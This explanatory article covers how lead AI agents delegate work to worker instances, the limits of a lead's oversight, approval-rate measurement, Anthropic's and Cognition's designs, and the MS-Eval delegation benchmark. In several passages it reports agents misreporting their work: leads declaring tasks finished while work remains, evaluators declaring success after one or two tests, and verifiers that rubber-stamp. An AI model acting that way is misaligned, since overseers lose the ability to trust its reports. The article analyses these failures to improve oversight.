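# Delegation and oversight between lead and worker instances in deployed agent systems

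## How a lead agent hands work to other instances

In delegation between AI instances, one running copy of a language model splits a task, gives the parts to other running copies, and combines their results. Companies use it to search the web, as in Anthropic's research tool, and to write and review software. One office experiment used it to run a shop, where an agent named Seymour Cash managed the agent that served customers. As with a human manager, the questions are whether the lead explains the job properly, divides it sensibly, and notices when the work that comes back is wrong.

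A language model reads and produces text, which its maker measures and bills in tokens, units of roughly a short word. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own instructions and its own context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. Two instances of the same model have the same training, but neither has access to the other's context window.

On its own, a model only produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around it that supplies tools such as web search or a file editor, passes messages and starts new instances. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that carry out digital work, defines an agent as the model and the harness together. The model proposes an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a shorter definition, models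 "autonomously using tools in a loop" (quoted in *Anthropic*, a blog post by the programmer Willison on the company's research tool). The lead agent is the instance that plans, assigns work and produces the final result. Developers also call it an orchestrator, planner or manager. A worker, or subagent, is an instance that receives one assignment and returns a report. Workers may run on the same model as the lead or on a cheaper one.

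Such products spread quickly in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI both released tools for managing teams of agents on February 5, when no independent evaluation had shown that they reliably beat a single developer working alone, according to Ars Technica's *AI companies want you to stop chatting with bots* (2026). By mid-March, Willison's *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex* (2026) listed seven coding tools that supported subagents. Delegation has since moved towards being the default. In Anthropic's hosted agent service, the newest configuration type turns delegation on unless the developer turns it off, according to the company's guide *Multiagent orchestration*. The "Ultra" setting of ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks, lets the model delegate without being asked, according to OpenAI. More than 5 million people a week use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT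 is now a partner for your most ambitious work*, though that figure includes use without workers.

### One task, step by step

OpenAI gives developers a small example in which its GPT-6 Astra model is the lead. A user pastes in notes on two software releases. Release A adds a date filter to search, and existing queries still work. Release B changes an export function to return a download link instead of the file, so customers must update their own programs. The user wants one labelled summary and asks for two workers.

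The lead begins with a plan. Here the user has already decided how to split the work, but often the lead has to decide whether to delegate at all. According to Anthropic, the model in its coding agent, Claude Code, bases that decision on the user's request, the current context and a short description of each available worker. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* gives the rule of thumb that a task is a good candidate for delegation if it requires exploring ten or more files or contains three or more independent pieces.

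Next the lead writes the handoff, the message that gives a worker its task. For release B, it might ask the worker to extract the changes customers will notice and the steps they must take, using only the notes supplied. Anthropic, again as quoted by Willison, advises that every handoff include an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Teaching slides from UT Austin call these items a four-field contract and add a budget to the boundaries.

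The lead starts a worker by making a tool call, a structured request that the harness reads and executes. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a guide for programmers, describes six such actions: creating a worker, queuing a message for it, assigning it more work, waiting for an update, interrupting it, and listing all the agents and their status. When the lead creates a worker, the harness opens a new context window, puts the handoff in it and lets the worker run. Products cap how many workers can run at once (20 by default in Claude Code, three or six in OpenAI's two services), which somewhat limits overspawning, or starting more workers than the task can use.

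The worker then reads, calls tools, retries when something fails, and writes its report. In Claude Code it does this in the background by default, and the report reaches the lead in a later turn. OpenAI warns that a completed "wait" action does not mean the worker has finished, so the lead has to check what came back.

Once the lead has the worker's report, it can use the report as it stands, send the worker a follow-up, do the work itself, or assign the same task again (re-delegation). In the release-notes example, the lead finishes the job by merging two short reports into one summary.

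### What the worker and the lead cannot see

A worker normally starts with a fresh context window. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Subagents in the SDK*, the window contains the worker's standing instructions, the handoff, descriptions of its tools, and usually the project's instruction file. It does not contain the user's conversation with the lead, the results of the lead's tool calls, or the lead's own instructions. The worker therefore receives the user's request only in the lead's paraphrase. This is true even when a Claude Code user picks a worker by name, because the message still goes to the lead, which writes the worker's task.

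A worker summarizing release B can't tell that release A exists, or that anyone will merge the two summaries. If the user mentioned an hour ago that most customers rely on the export function, the worker won't know unless the lead included that in the handoff. Some products offer a fork, which is a worker that inherits the whole conversation so far. A fork has more context, but it lacks the clean start that is often the reason for delegating.

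The lead receives only a worker's final message, while the intermediate steps stay in the worker's context. If one worker finds the answer in an official document and another fails twice and then guesses from a forum post, their reports can read exactly alike. The harness warns the lead only about interruptions. Claude Code marks a report as partial if the worker ran out of turns, and tells the lead if a server error cut the worker off. A worker that finishes normally with a wrong answer triggers no warning. A person can usually open the full transcript afterwards, but the lead does not get it by default, and the lead may condense the report again before the user reads anything.

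This hardly matters in the release-notes example, because both sets of notes are in the lead's own context and it can compare them. It matters a good deal with a large body of code, because the worker read those dozens of files so that the lead would not have to. If the lead rereads them all to check the report, it loses the benefit of delegating.

### Why split the work, and what it costs

The main benefit of running subtasks in parallel is thoroughness, according to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*. Speed is a weaker reason to delegate. Independent subtasks that run in parallel take only as long as the slowest one, but Anthropic reports that multi-agent systems often take longer overall than a single agent because they do so much more computation in total. For example, four searches finish sooner in parallel than in sequence, but a single agent might have needed only two.

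Fresh context is probably the better argument for delegating. OpenAI's *Subagents* uses "context pollution" to mean that noisy output buries useful information, and "context rot" to mean that a model's performance declines as its window fills with less relevant detail. Anthropic gives the example of a customer-support agent that needs to look up an order while it diagnoses a technical fault. The order history takes up more than 2,000 tokens, but a worker can read all of it and return only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter.

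Specialisation is another reason to delegate. An agent with twenty or more tools often struggles to pick the right one, and some jobs call for conflicting instructions, such as being patient with customers and strict about code. Separate workers can each have their own instructions and a short list of tools. For example, a reviewer can be allowed to read files but not edit them, so it cannot break anything.

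However, in Anthropic's testing, multi-agent systems typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single instance doing the same task. Its earlier figures, which Willison quotes, were about 15 times the tokens of a chat for multi-agent systems and 4 times for single agents. The ratio between those two is just under four, at the low end of the newer range. All of these are the company's internal numbers.

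Every handoff also loses information. When Anthropic divided software work by role, with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. It now recommends dividing by context, so the agent that builds a feature also writes its tests. OpenAI similarly prefers one agent when each step depends on the last, or when several agents would compete for the same resource. That resource is commonly a file, because workers have separate context windows but often share a file system, and two that edit the same file can overwrite each other's changes. Anthropic has also seen teams spend months on elaborate multi-agent designs, then get equivalent results from a better prompt to one agent. This advice is easier to believe because Anthropic sells tokens, so it goes against the company's short-term interest.

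### Where a lead can exercise oversight

Mistakes are easiest to stop before the work starts, when a plan can be approved or refused, but current products give the lead little control at that stage. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature, off by default, in which a worker can begin in read-only mode, draft a plan and send the lead a request for approval. Claude Code then approves the plan on arrival, "without the lead reviewing it". The worker's later edits and commands still go through the usual permission checks, but a log of the lead's plan approvals would show a 100% approval rate regardless of the plans' quality. In Anthropic's hosted service, the lead can write a program, called a "dynamic workflow", that runs many workers in phases. The service has no approval step before the program runs. A developer can instruct the lead to describe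 the phases and wait for a go-ahead, but nothing enforces the instruction.

The lead can monitor workers while they run. OpenAI's listing action returns each worker's status and last task message, and the lead can respond with a correction or an interruption. But status is weak evidence that the work is going well, since a worker on the wrong track also looks busy. The lead has even less control in a dynamic workflow, where a program passes results from one worker to the next and the lead cannot send those workers follow-up messages.

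The most important step is the lead's decision to accept or reject the result. The lead can judge the work from the worker's report alone, or it can open the files and run the tests itself, which takes more effort but reveals more. After a rejection, it can resume the same worker, which keeps its full history, including any assumption that caused the mistake, or start a new one without that history. Developers can also add a script that stops anyone from marking a task complete until it meets some condition. Anthropic warns that leads sometimes declare a team finished while tasks remain open.

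The lead can also send the work to an evaluator agent, an instance that only tests or judges what another instance produced. The evaluator needs the work, the criteria and the means to test, but not the history. It also has no stake in the choices it is judging, which the UT Austin slides cite as a reason to give reviewers a fresh context. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the writing product Spiral uses an evaluator to score each draft against a set of editorial principles, and returns only the drafts that pass. The most significant evaluator failure Anthropic reports is running one or two tests, seeing them pass and declaring success.

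### Why an approval rate says nothing about oversight

Rubber-stamping means approving work at nearly the same rate whether or not it is sound. A lead that approves nearly everything may still be checking carefully, so a high approval rate is not enough to identify rubber-stamping. The explanation depends on two other rates. The detection rate is the share of faulty work that a checker rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound work that it rejects.

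In a hypothetical batch of 100 pieces of work, 20 are faulty. Lead A rejects 11 pieces, all of them faulty. Lead B rejects 11 at random, so on average about 2 of them are faulty and 9 are sound.

| | Lead A | Lead B (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty pieces rejected, of 20 | 11 | 2.2 |
| Sound pieces rejected, of 80 | 0 | 8.8 |
| Detection rate | 55% | 11% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 11% |
| Approval rate | 89% | 89% |
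| Faulty share of approved work | 10% | 20% |

Both leads approve 89% of the work they receive. Lead A's review cuts the share of faulty work from 20% to about 10%, but the share is still 20% after Lead B's review.

The general relation is short. If *p* is the share of work that is faulty, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, then

approval rate = 1 − [*p* × *D* + (1 − *p*) × *F*]

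The same approval rate can result from many pairs of *D* and *F*. If 20 pieces are faulty and the lead rejects 11 pieces, it may have caught anywhere from 0% of the faulty ones, if all 11 were sound, to 55%, if all 11 were faulty. A lead that approves everything may be right to do so, since its workers may have made no mistakes.

The detection rate alone can also mislead. A lead that rejects every piece has detection and false-alarm rates of 100%, and each false alarm can mean having a second worker redo good work. The gap between the two rates is a better measure. It is 55 percentage points for lead A and zero for lead B, which is a rubber stamp despite its 11 rejections because it rejects good work as often as faulty work. Measuring the gap requires knowing, independently of the lead's verdict, which pieces were faulty. An experimenter can know this by planting the faults, but a company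 can't learn it from a log of approvals alone.

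## Anthropic's research tool: vague instructions, repeated searches and too many subagents

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes fairly frankly how the company's lead agent went wrong at first and how its engineers responded, though it gives no detection or false-alarm rates. The system, called Research, is a feature of the Claude assistant that searches the web, a user's Google Workspace files and other connected services, then writes a report with citations. In the version Anthropic tested, the lead was Claude Opus 4 and the workers were Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller and cheaper model, so the stronger model gave the instructions. Both models are now well out of date, and current ones may make these mistakes less often. But a human manager could make most of them too, and the fixes have become standard advice.

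### How a query moves through the system

In Anthropic's example, a user asks for a list of companies building AI agents in 2025. The lead first works out in writing which tools fit the task, how complex the question is, how many workers to start and what each one should do. It then saves this plan to a memory outside its context window, because the system cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens and the lead could otherwise lose its record of how it divided the work.

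Next, the lead starts three to five workers at the same time. Each worker searches, reviews the results, identifies gaps and adjusts its next query. It can also use three or more tools at once. Anthropic credits these two kinds of parallel work with cutting research time by up to 90% on complex queries. The comparison is with an earlier version of Research that searched one step at a time, so it doesn't contradict the company's later remark that multi-agent systems are often slower than a single agent.

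The workers return their findings to the lead, which combines them and decides whether they are enough. If not, it can start more workers or change its strategy. Once it has enough, it passes everything to a separate instance called the CitationAgent, which goes through the documents and the draft report to find where each citation belongs. The report then goes to the user.

This sequence includes little checking. The lead mainly decides whether the findings are sufficient, not whether they are correct. Each worker judges the quality of its own search results and gives the lead a condensed version. The CitationAgent handles both the finished claims and the underlying documents, so it is well placed to notice an unsupported claim. But its job is to place citations, and Anthropic doesn't describe what happens when it can't find a source for a sentence.

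### What went wrong at first

Early versions of the research tool started 50 workers for simple queries and searched the web endlessly for sources that did not exist, and agents distracted each other with constant updates. To find out why, Anthropic's engineers ran simulations with the system's exact prompts and tools and watched the agents work step by step. Agents kept working after they had enough results, wrote search queries so long and specific that few pages matched, and picked the wrong tools. For example, an agent that searches the web for something that exists only in a company's Slack messages cannot find it.

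In several of these cases, the agents didn't stop when they should have. A worker told only to "find the source for X" has no obvious point at which to report that no such source exists, because one more search always seems like it might succeed. The lead could set a limit, but only if it thinks to do so before the worker starts.

The early agents also consistently chose content farms, websites that mass-produce pages to rank well in search engines, over more authoritative academic papers and personal blogs that ranked lower. Human testers noticed this, and Anthropic added guidance on source quality to the prompts. The lead was poorly placed to catch the problem because workers that all favour highly ranked pages will tend to produce reports that agree, which looks like confirmation.

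### Rewriting the semiconductor handoff

Anthropic initially let the lead write short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker explored the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. All three had followed the instruction, but "the semiconductor shortage" could mean either episode, and each worker had to guess which without seeing what the others had guessed.

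The repair was to teach the lead to write the four-part handoff described earlier. Anthropic doesn't print a corrected version of the semiconductor handoff, but it is easy enough to write one. Suppose the user wants to know whether the chip shortage of 2021 could happen again. The lead might send the first worker this:

| Part | Handoff to the first worker |
|---|---|
| Objective | Find out what caused the 2021 shortage of chips for cars and when it eased. The user wants to know whether it could happen again, so say which causes were one-off events. |
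| Output format | At most five causes. For each, give a date, one figure, a link and the sentence in the source that supports it. List anything you looked for and could not find. |
| Tools and sources | Use web search, starting with short, broad queries. Prefer company filings and government reports to news summaries. |
| Boundaries | Cover 2020 to 2023 only. A second worker is covering supply in 2025, and a third is covering new factories and subsidies. If you find something that bears on their work, mention it in one line and move on. Stop after 15 tool calls. |

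The second and third workers would get the same format with different objectives. The boundaries prevent the duplication Anthropic saw, because each worker is told which parts are assigned to others. Asking a worker to list what it couldn't find lets it stop without a complete answer, which should help with the endless searches. The supporting sentences let the lead check a claim against a quotation without opening the page.

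Simply making the original instruction longer would not have fixed it. The UT Austin slides illustrate this with a vague request that ends "Be thorough", which adds words without telling the worker which question to answer, which sources to use or when to stop. Their better version tells the worker to use only official Anthropic sources, return no more than five claims with exact supporting passages, avoid surveying products and stop at three sources.

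To write a good handoff, the lead must first know something about the subject. A lead that doesn't know there were two shortages can't separate them in its instructions. The production prompt that Willison quotes therefore tells the lead to do any quick initial investigation itself before it starts workers, and to leave the extensive searching to them. But a lead that investigates too much does the workers' job and fills its own context window.

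Boundaries can also lead a worker to omit useful findings. The first worker might find that a cause of the 2021 shortage was still present in 2025, and a strict reading of its instructions would have it leave that out. The line about mentioning such findings is meant to prevent this, but it depends on the worker recognizing what matters to other workers whose work it can't see.

### Rules for how much effort to spend

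Better handoffs do nothing about 50 workers on a simple question. Anthropic found that agents struggled to judge how much effort a task deserved, so it wrote rules into the lead's prompt:

| Type of query | Agents | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact-finding | 1 | 3 to 10 |
| Direct comparison | 2 to 4 subagents | 10 to 15 each |
| Complex research | More than 10 subagents, with clearly divided responsibilities | No figure given |

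A comparison can therefore take 20 to 60 calls in total. With the early behaviour, 50 workers making only three calls each would have used 150 calls on a simple question, at least 15 times what the rules now allow.

These rules work around the lead's poor judgement without improving it. People at Anthropic decided how much work a simple query deserves, so the lead only has to recognize which type of query it has. That is easier, but the lead can still get it wrong because many questions look simple until someone tries to answer them. However, the prompt also requires the lead to create multiple workers in parallel at the start ("MUST"), typically three, unless the query is straightforward. This is good for speed, but it makes delegation the default for queries of moderate difficulty, and later benchmarks have measured how often leads delegate needlessly.

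Anthropic says the effort rules help the lead allocate resources and keep it from putting too much effort into simple queries, but it doesn't report how many workers were started or searches duplicated before and after the change. The closest it comes to a measured fix is for a badly described tool. Anthropic had an agent try the tool dozens of times and rewrite its description, and agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. The company also warns that small changes to the lead can unpredictably change how the workers behave, so fixing one instruction may affect more than the problem it was meant to solve.

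### How much of the gain comes from delegation

Anthropic reports that Research outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal evaluation. This is a relative figure, and the company doesn't publish the two scores. If the evaluation has a maximum of 100, the single agent scored at most 52.6 (100 / 1.902), which left a lot of room for improvement.

One task was to identify every board member of the companies in the information technology section of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The lead split the task among workers, and the system found the answers. The single agent searched slowly, one step after another, and failed. This task is close to an ideal case for delegation because there are many companies, the same instructions work for all of them, and finding one company's board members doesn't depend on finding another's.

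Research probably used more tokens than the single agent it was compared with. Anthropic says that in typical use, multi-agent systems use 15 times as many tokens as a chat and single agents use 4 times as many, a ratio of 3.75. The company doesn't report the ratio for the evaluation, but if it was similar, Research scored 1.9 times as high with 3.75 times the tokens, or about half as many points per token. The difference in cost would have been smaller, since many of those tokens came from the cheaper model.

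Anthropic says multi-agent systems work mainly because they "help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". Its evidence comes from BrowseComp, which tests whether agents can locate hard-to-find information. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, and token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%.

The 80% figure comes from BrowseComp and the 90.2% gain from an internal evaluation, so they don't show that token use accounts for 80% of the gain. The 80% is also variance explained, which measures how closely token use and performance move together. If the relationship is linear, it is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.9. It doesn't establish what would happen if someone gave a single agent more tokens. A run may use more tokens because it has found a promising trail, in which case success is partly causing the higher token use.

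The effects of token use and delegation are also hard to separate. A single agent can't use four times as many tokens without running into context rot, and starting workers with fresh context windows is one way to put more tokens to good use. On this reading, delegation helps by adding capacity, and the 90.2% figure is only weak evidence that the lead manages its workers well.

A third group in the experiment would help to settle this, but Anthropic reports no such comparison. It could give several Claude Opus 4 agents the whole question each, with no lead or division of labour, and merge their answers, using about as many tokens in total as Research does. If they scored nearly as well as Research, most of the gain would come from using more tokens. If Research still scored much higher, the way the lead divides the work would be improving the results.

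In this comparison, the workers also ran on a weaker model than the single agent did, which should have put Research at a disadvantage. However, Anthropic describes using a model to grade research reports partly on completeness. If the internal evaluation used the same criteria, it would tend to favour whichever system collected more material.

Anthropic found that upgrading workers from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 would improve performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget would. A company that can wait for the next model might get much of the benefit of a team of agents without managing one.

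### Why a lead that waits cannot steer

As Anthropic described it in 2025, Research ran its workers synchronously, so the lead waited for every worker in a batch to finish before doing anything else. Its next turn came only after all the tool calls that started the workers had returned. Until then, it could not notice that a worker had misread its task or send a correction.

Suppose three workers need two, three and fifteen minutes, and the slowest one misunderstands its handoff in the first minute. The lead finds out after fifteen minutes at the earliest, and only then can a replacement worker start. The lead also can't stop the other two workers if the first one finds a document after two minutes that answers the whole question. The workers have no way to coordinate among themselves either.

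This is one reason the lead's instructions have to be so complete. Unlike a human manager, who can clarify a vague instruction later, the lead in Research had to put everything into the first message.

Anthropic expected the benefits of asynchronous execution, in which the lead keeps working while its workers run, to eventually outweigh the difficulties of coordinating results, keeping the agents' picture of the work consistent and stopping errors from spreading between workers. Claude Code now works this way by default, but checking on workers still uses up the lead's context. *The Orchestrator's Tax*, an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, describes a session in which three workers finished in about 12 minutes instead of roughly 25. At one point the lead suggested checking on them, and the tool it used returned a worker's full raw transcript, tens of thousands of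 tokens long, into the lead's context. A short status message would have used less context but revealed less about whether the work was any good.

### Cognition's objection

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published the essay "Don't Build Multi-Agents" the day before Anthropic's account appeared. Its author, co-founder Walden Yan, later explained the argument in an interview, jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025).

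Yan's example is a clone of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. A lead asks one worker to build the background and another to build the bird. The first worker builds a background that looks like a Mario game, and the second builds a bird that belongs in a different game. Each has done roughly what the lead asked, but the lead now has to combine pieces that don't fit together.

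The essay draws two principles from cases like this. *Context Engineering* (Antonelli, 2025) quotes the first as "share full agent traces, not just individual messages". A trace is the complete record of what an agent has done, including the files it examined, the questions it asked and the answers it received. The second is that actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions lead to bad results. For example, a worker that draws a bird also chooses a style, a scale and a colour scheme, even if nobody asked it to.

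Yan then considers the obvious fixes. Giving every worker the lead's full context helps with misunderstandings, but workers running in parallel still can't see each other's choices. They may pick different styles, call different programming interfaces or write the same code twice. Running the workers one after another solves this, since the second can see everything the first decided, but the context then keeps growing until the model can no longer process it well. Cognition trained a specialized model to compress the history while keeping the important details, though Yan concedes that this takes serious investment and isn't worthwhile for everyone.

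Anthropic's four-part handoff addresses only the first of these problems. It gives each worker more detail about its own task and some information about who is covering what, but it can't include decisions that nobody has made yet. For the Flappy Bird clone, the lead would have to specify the art style, dimensions and physics before any worker started, which would mean making most of the difficult decisions itself.

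### Why research divides more cleanly than coding

The usual reply is that reading is easier to do in parallel than writing. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, made this argument in a comparison of the two essays. Research is mostly reading. Two workers who read the same page only waste some tokens, but two workers writing code that has to run together can break each other's work.

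In *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*, Floyd argues that reading versus writing is only a quick proxy for whether one piece involves a choice that the other pieces depend on. This explains why sharing the full context does not fix the problem in the game example. The bird and the background have to match, and two subagents choosing independently can still choose differently, however much information they share.

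Anthropic and Cognition agreed on more than the title of Cognition's essay suggests. Anthropic wrote that multi-agent systems are a poor fit for domains, such as coding, where agents must share the same context or depend heavily on each other. It added that agents were "not yet great at coordinating and delegating" in real time. Yan made an exception for workers that only read. He pointed out that the designers of Claude Code and OpenCode, another coding agent, were careful to limit their subagents to tasks such as listing a project's files or looking through its code.

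Some experimental evidence supports the idea that a task's structure matters most. ZURB's *Five agents is not a strategy* reports that Google Research tested 180 agent setups across five architectures. Multi-agent setups improved results by up to 81% on tasks that could run in parallel, but every multi-agent variant did worse on tasks that required sequential reasoning, by 39% to 70%.

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* agrees that the large gains come only where a task splits into parts that need little shared context, but calls the proportion of such tasks an open problem. In its view, most economically relevant tasks can be split this way, partly because workers can occasionally share context when they need to.

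Cognition's problem of conflicting implicit decisions also affects research to some extent. The semiconductor workers each implicitly decided which shortage to study, and their decisions conflicted. Yan also noted that read-only workers can return contradictory information, which the lead must then resolve without the context behind either answer. One worker might report that the chip shortage ended in 2022 and another that it lasted into 2023, because they defined a shortage differently. A lead that has only their two short reports can't tell whether the workers used different definitions or one of them made an error. It can ask both to explain, or it can pick one answer and write it up without mentioning the conflict.

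Anthropic's account includes a partial remedy for information lost between the workers and the lead. Workers can save their full output to files and send the lead only a reference, which avoids repeated summarizing. The details remain available to any agent that needs them, though the lead may not open the file.

### What both companies have said since

Cognition revised its position on April 22, 2026. In a post titled "Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working", Yan wrote that "a narrower class works", in which additional agents "contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded", according to Cognition's summary. This means several agents may read, review and advise, but only one at a time makes changes. Cognition revisited the question partly because of demand. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), a detailed summary of the post, reports that use of Devin had grown about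 eightfold in six months even among the company's most conservative enterprise customers. Users were already running several agents at once and struggling to manage them.

In the first arrangement Cognition recommends, one Devin agent writes code and a separate agent reviews it without seeing the first agent's history. This deliberately departs from the 2025 principle of sharing everything. A coding agent that has worked for hours is prone to context rot. The reviewer starts from the changed code and must work out what it does, so it is freer to question choices that the coding agent took for granted, including insecure ones that the user asked for. The coding agent then uses its knowledge of the user's instructions to decide which of the reviewer's complaints to act on. This prevents endless loops and unwanted changes, but it also lets the coding agent judge criticism of its own code.

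Cognition reports that the reviewer catches an average of two bugs per pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and that about 58% of them are severe. These figures are good evidence that the reviewer finds real problems, but they don't measure what share of all bugs it catches or how often it objects to sound code.

In the second arrangement, a small, fast model does the work and asks a larger model for help when it gets stuck, so the weaker model decides when to delegate. Cognition tried this with its own SWE-1.5 as the small model and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the adviser, and concluded that SWE-1.5 was not good enough at knowing when to ask or what to ask. It got better results by giving the adviser a copy of the full context and having the small model ask something broad, such as what it should do next, because a model needs to understand the problem already to ask a good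 narrow question. The arrangement worked best between two strong models, where the decision was mostly about which one was better at a particular kind of task, such as debugging or writing tests.

The third arrangement is the closest to Anthropic's. A manager Devin splits a large job, starts child Devins, follows their progress and combines the results. Each child runs in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer, so the children can't overwrite each other's files. They can still make incompatible choices, which is the Flappy Bird problem on a larger scale, and the manager has to divide the job to prevent this. Cognition says it hasn't yet solved how a child should pass on a discovery that affects the other children's work. It dismisses looser designs, in which networks of agents negotiate with each other, as mostly a distraction.

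Anthropic describes the same difficulty in Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide published on April 10, twelve days before Cognition's post. The guide compares five ways of organizing agents:

| Pattern | How it works | Where it struggles |
|---|---|---|
| Generator-verifier | One agent produces work and another accepts it or sends it back with feedback | Vague criteria lead to rubber-stamping, and the loop can stall |
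| Orchestrator-subagent | A lead assigns short, bounded tasks and combines the results | The lead becomes an information bottleneck |
| Agent teams | Long-lived workers take tasks from a shared queue and build up experience | Workers can't easily share findings, and their outputs may conflict |
| Message bus | Agents publish events, and a router sends each event to the agents that handle it | A misrouted event can fail silently |
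| Shared state | Agents read and write a common store, with no central coordinator | Agents may duplicate work or respond to each other indefinitely |

Research uses the orchestrator-subagent pattern. The guide's example of the bottleneck is a code review in which a lead asks one worker to look for security flaws and another to assess the software's architecture. The security worker finds a login flaw that should change the architecture worker's conclusions. The workers can communicate only through the lead, so the lead has to recognize that the flaw matters to the architecture worker and pass it on. According to Anthropic, critical details are often lost or summarized away after several such handoffs.

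Shared state removes the bottleneck, since every agent can see every finding immediately. But it brings back some of Research's early failures. Two agents may follow the same lead, or they may keep responding to each other's findings and use up tokens. Anthropic advises deciding in advance what will end the work, such as a time limit, a number of rounds without new findings, or an agent whose only job is to judge whether the answer is good enough.

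The guide also warns against giving verifiers vague instructions. An agent told only to check whether work is good will approve whatever it receives. Anthropic thinks the most common mistake is building the checking loop without defining what the check involves.

Anthropic recommends starting with a lead and subagents for most purposes, because that pattern covers the widest range of problems with the least coordination. This advice is for teams that have already decided they need several agents. Anthropic argues in its January 2026 guide that most teams don't need more than one, according to a summary on the blog gu-log (2026).

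By October 22, 2026, Anthropic was publishing advice on how to merge subagents back into the main agent, saying that using fewer of them can improve quality while reducing cost and delay. It recommends disclosing context and tools progressively, so that a single agent loads instructions or a tool only when the task calls for them. This keeps much of the clutter out of the context window, which was one of the main reasons to use a subagent, and avoids a handoff that might leave something out. It doesn't help with a job like the S&P 500 boards, where the problem is the amount of reading.

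## Benchmarks of when to delegate: needless, missing and incomplete handoffs

Anthropic based its effort rules for its research tool, and its later advice to merge subagents back into one agent, on experience with its own models. In 2026, several research groups began testing how well models in general decide when to delegate. The most direct test, *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), gave eight models 166 office tasks and compared each model's use of workers with a plan that annotators had written in advance.

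### Scoring the decision to delegate

The tasks cover eight kinds of work, such as running university courses, analysing stocks and reviewing academic papers. Each model does every task twice, once as a single agent and once as a lead that can start workers. The workers apparently run on the same model as the lead.

For each task, the annotators planned when the lead should start a group of workers, what type each worker should be and which part of the job each should do. They aimed to run as much as possible in parallel and to keep large amounts of reading out of the lead's context window. On this basis, they decided that the lead should use workers on 89 tasks and can do the other 77 efficiently by itself. The under-delegation rate is the share of the 89 tasks on which the lead starts no workers, and the over-delegation rate is the share of the 77 on which it starts at least one.

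Both rates treat a task with one unnecessary worker the same as one with thirty. Another score compares the delegated work with the plan piece by piece, but it counts workers that search for the same thing as one piece. If 50 subagents all looked for the same fact, as could have happened in Anthropic's early research tool, they would count as one. MS-Eval is therefore better at detecting delegation that shouldn't have happened at all than at detecting overspawning in the strict sense.

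### Counting steps when workers run in parallel

MS-Eval measures speed in critical steps, a measure it takes from Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. A step is one round in which an agent calls tools or returns text. When several workers run at once, only the slowest one counts. For a run with *T* stages,

critical steps = Σ (from *t* = 1 to *T*) [ *S*main(*t*) + max over *i* of *S*sub,*i*(*t*) ]

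Here *S*main(*t*) is the number of steps the lead takes in stage *t*, usually one, and *S*sub,*i*(*t*) is the number that worker *i* takes in the same stage. Suppose a lead takes three steps: it reads a request, starts three workers, and writes the answer. The workers need 4, 6 and 15 steps. The table shows this run and three variations on it.

| Arrangement | Critical steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|
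| Three workers in parallel | 1 + (1 + 15) + 1 = 18 | 28 |
| The same work divided evenly (8, 8 and 9 steps) | 1 + (1 + 9) + 1 = 12 | 28 |
| The original workers, one after another | 1 + (1 + 4) + (1 + 6) + (1 + 15) + 1 = 30 | 30 |
| The original workers in parallel, plus a fourth that repeats 10 steps of searching | 1 + (1 + 15) + 1 = 18 | 38 |

Dividing the work evenly saves a third of the critical steps, and running the workers one at a time removes the time saving altogether. The last row shows that critical steps, which measure waiting time, miss wasted work. The fourth worker adds ten steps but finishes before the slowest worker, so the number of critical steps stays the same. MS-Eval reports the cost in dollars separately.

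### How delegation made tasks slower or wrong

One task asks for course enrolment data as a spreadsheet, a slide deck and an online sheet. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol needed 25 steps to do this alone but 63 as a lead, because it ran four workers one after another. Ding and colleagues class this as parallelism that never materialized, since the plan called for workers. GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, ran its workers in parallel and finished in 23 critical steps, 13 fewer than it needed alone.

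A literature review by DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a clearer case of needless delegation. The lead gave five topics to five researchers, as the plan recommended, then started a sixth worker to put the results into a Word document. That worker took 70 of the run's 97 steps, more than the 51 the single agent needed for the entire task. The annotators thought the lead could easily have written the document itself.

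On another task, about the workload of teaching assistants, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 21 steps when it worked alone but failed after 41 steps when it delegated as the lead. A data-analysis worker stopped after a few steps and returned an incomplete summary. The workers that built the deliverables used the summary without checking it, so the error spread to the rest of the job.

### Results by model

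| Model | Starts workers when the plan calls for them | Starts workers when it doesn't | Gap (points) | Change in success rate compared with working alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 17% | 33 | +10.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61% | 30% | 31 | −4.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 91% | 65% | 26 | +4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83% | 57% | 26 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 84% | 60% | 25 | +10.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73% | 51% | 22 | +1.2 |
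| MiniMax-M3 | 20% | 9% | 11 | +3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 94% | −1 | −21.7 |

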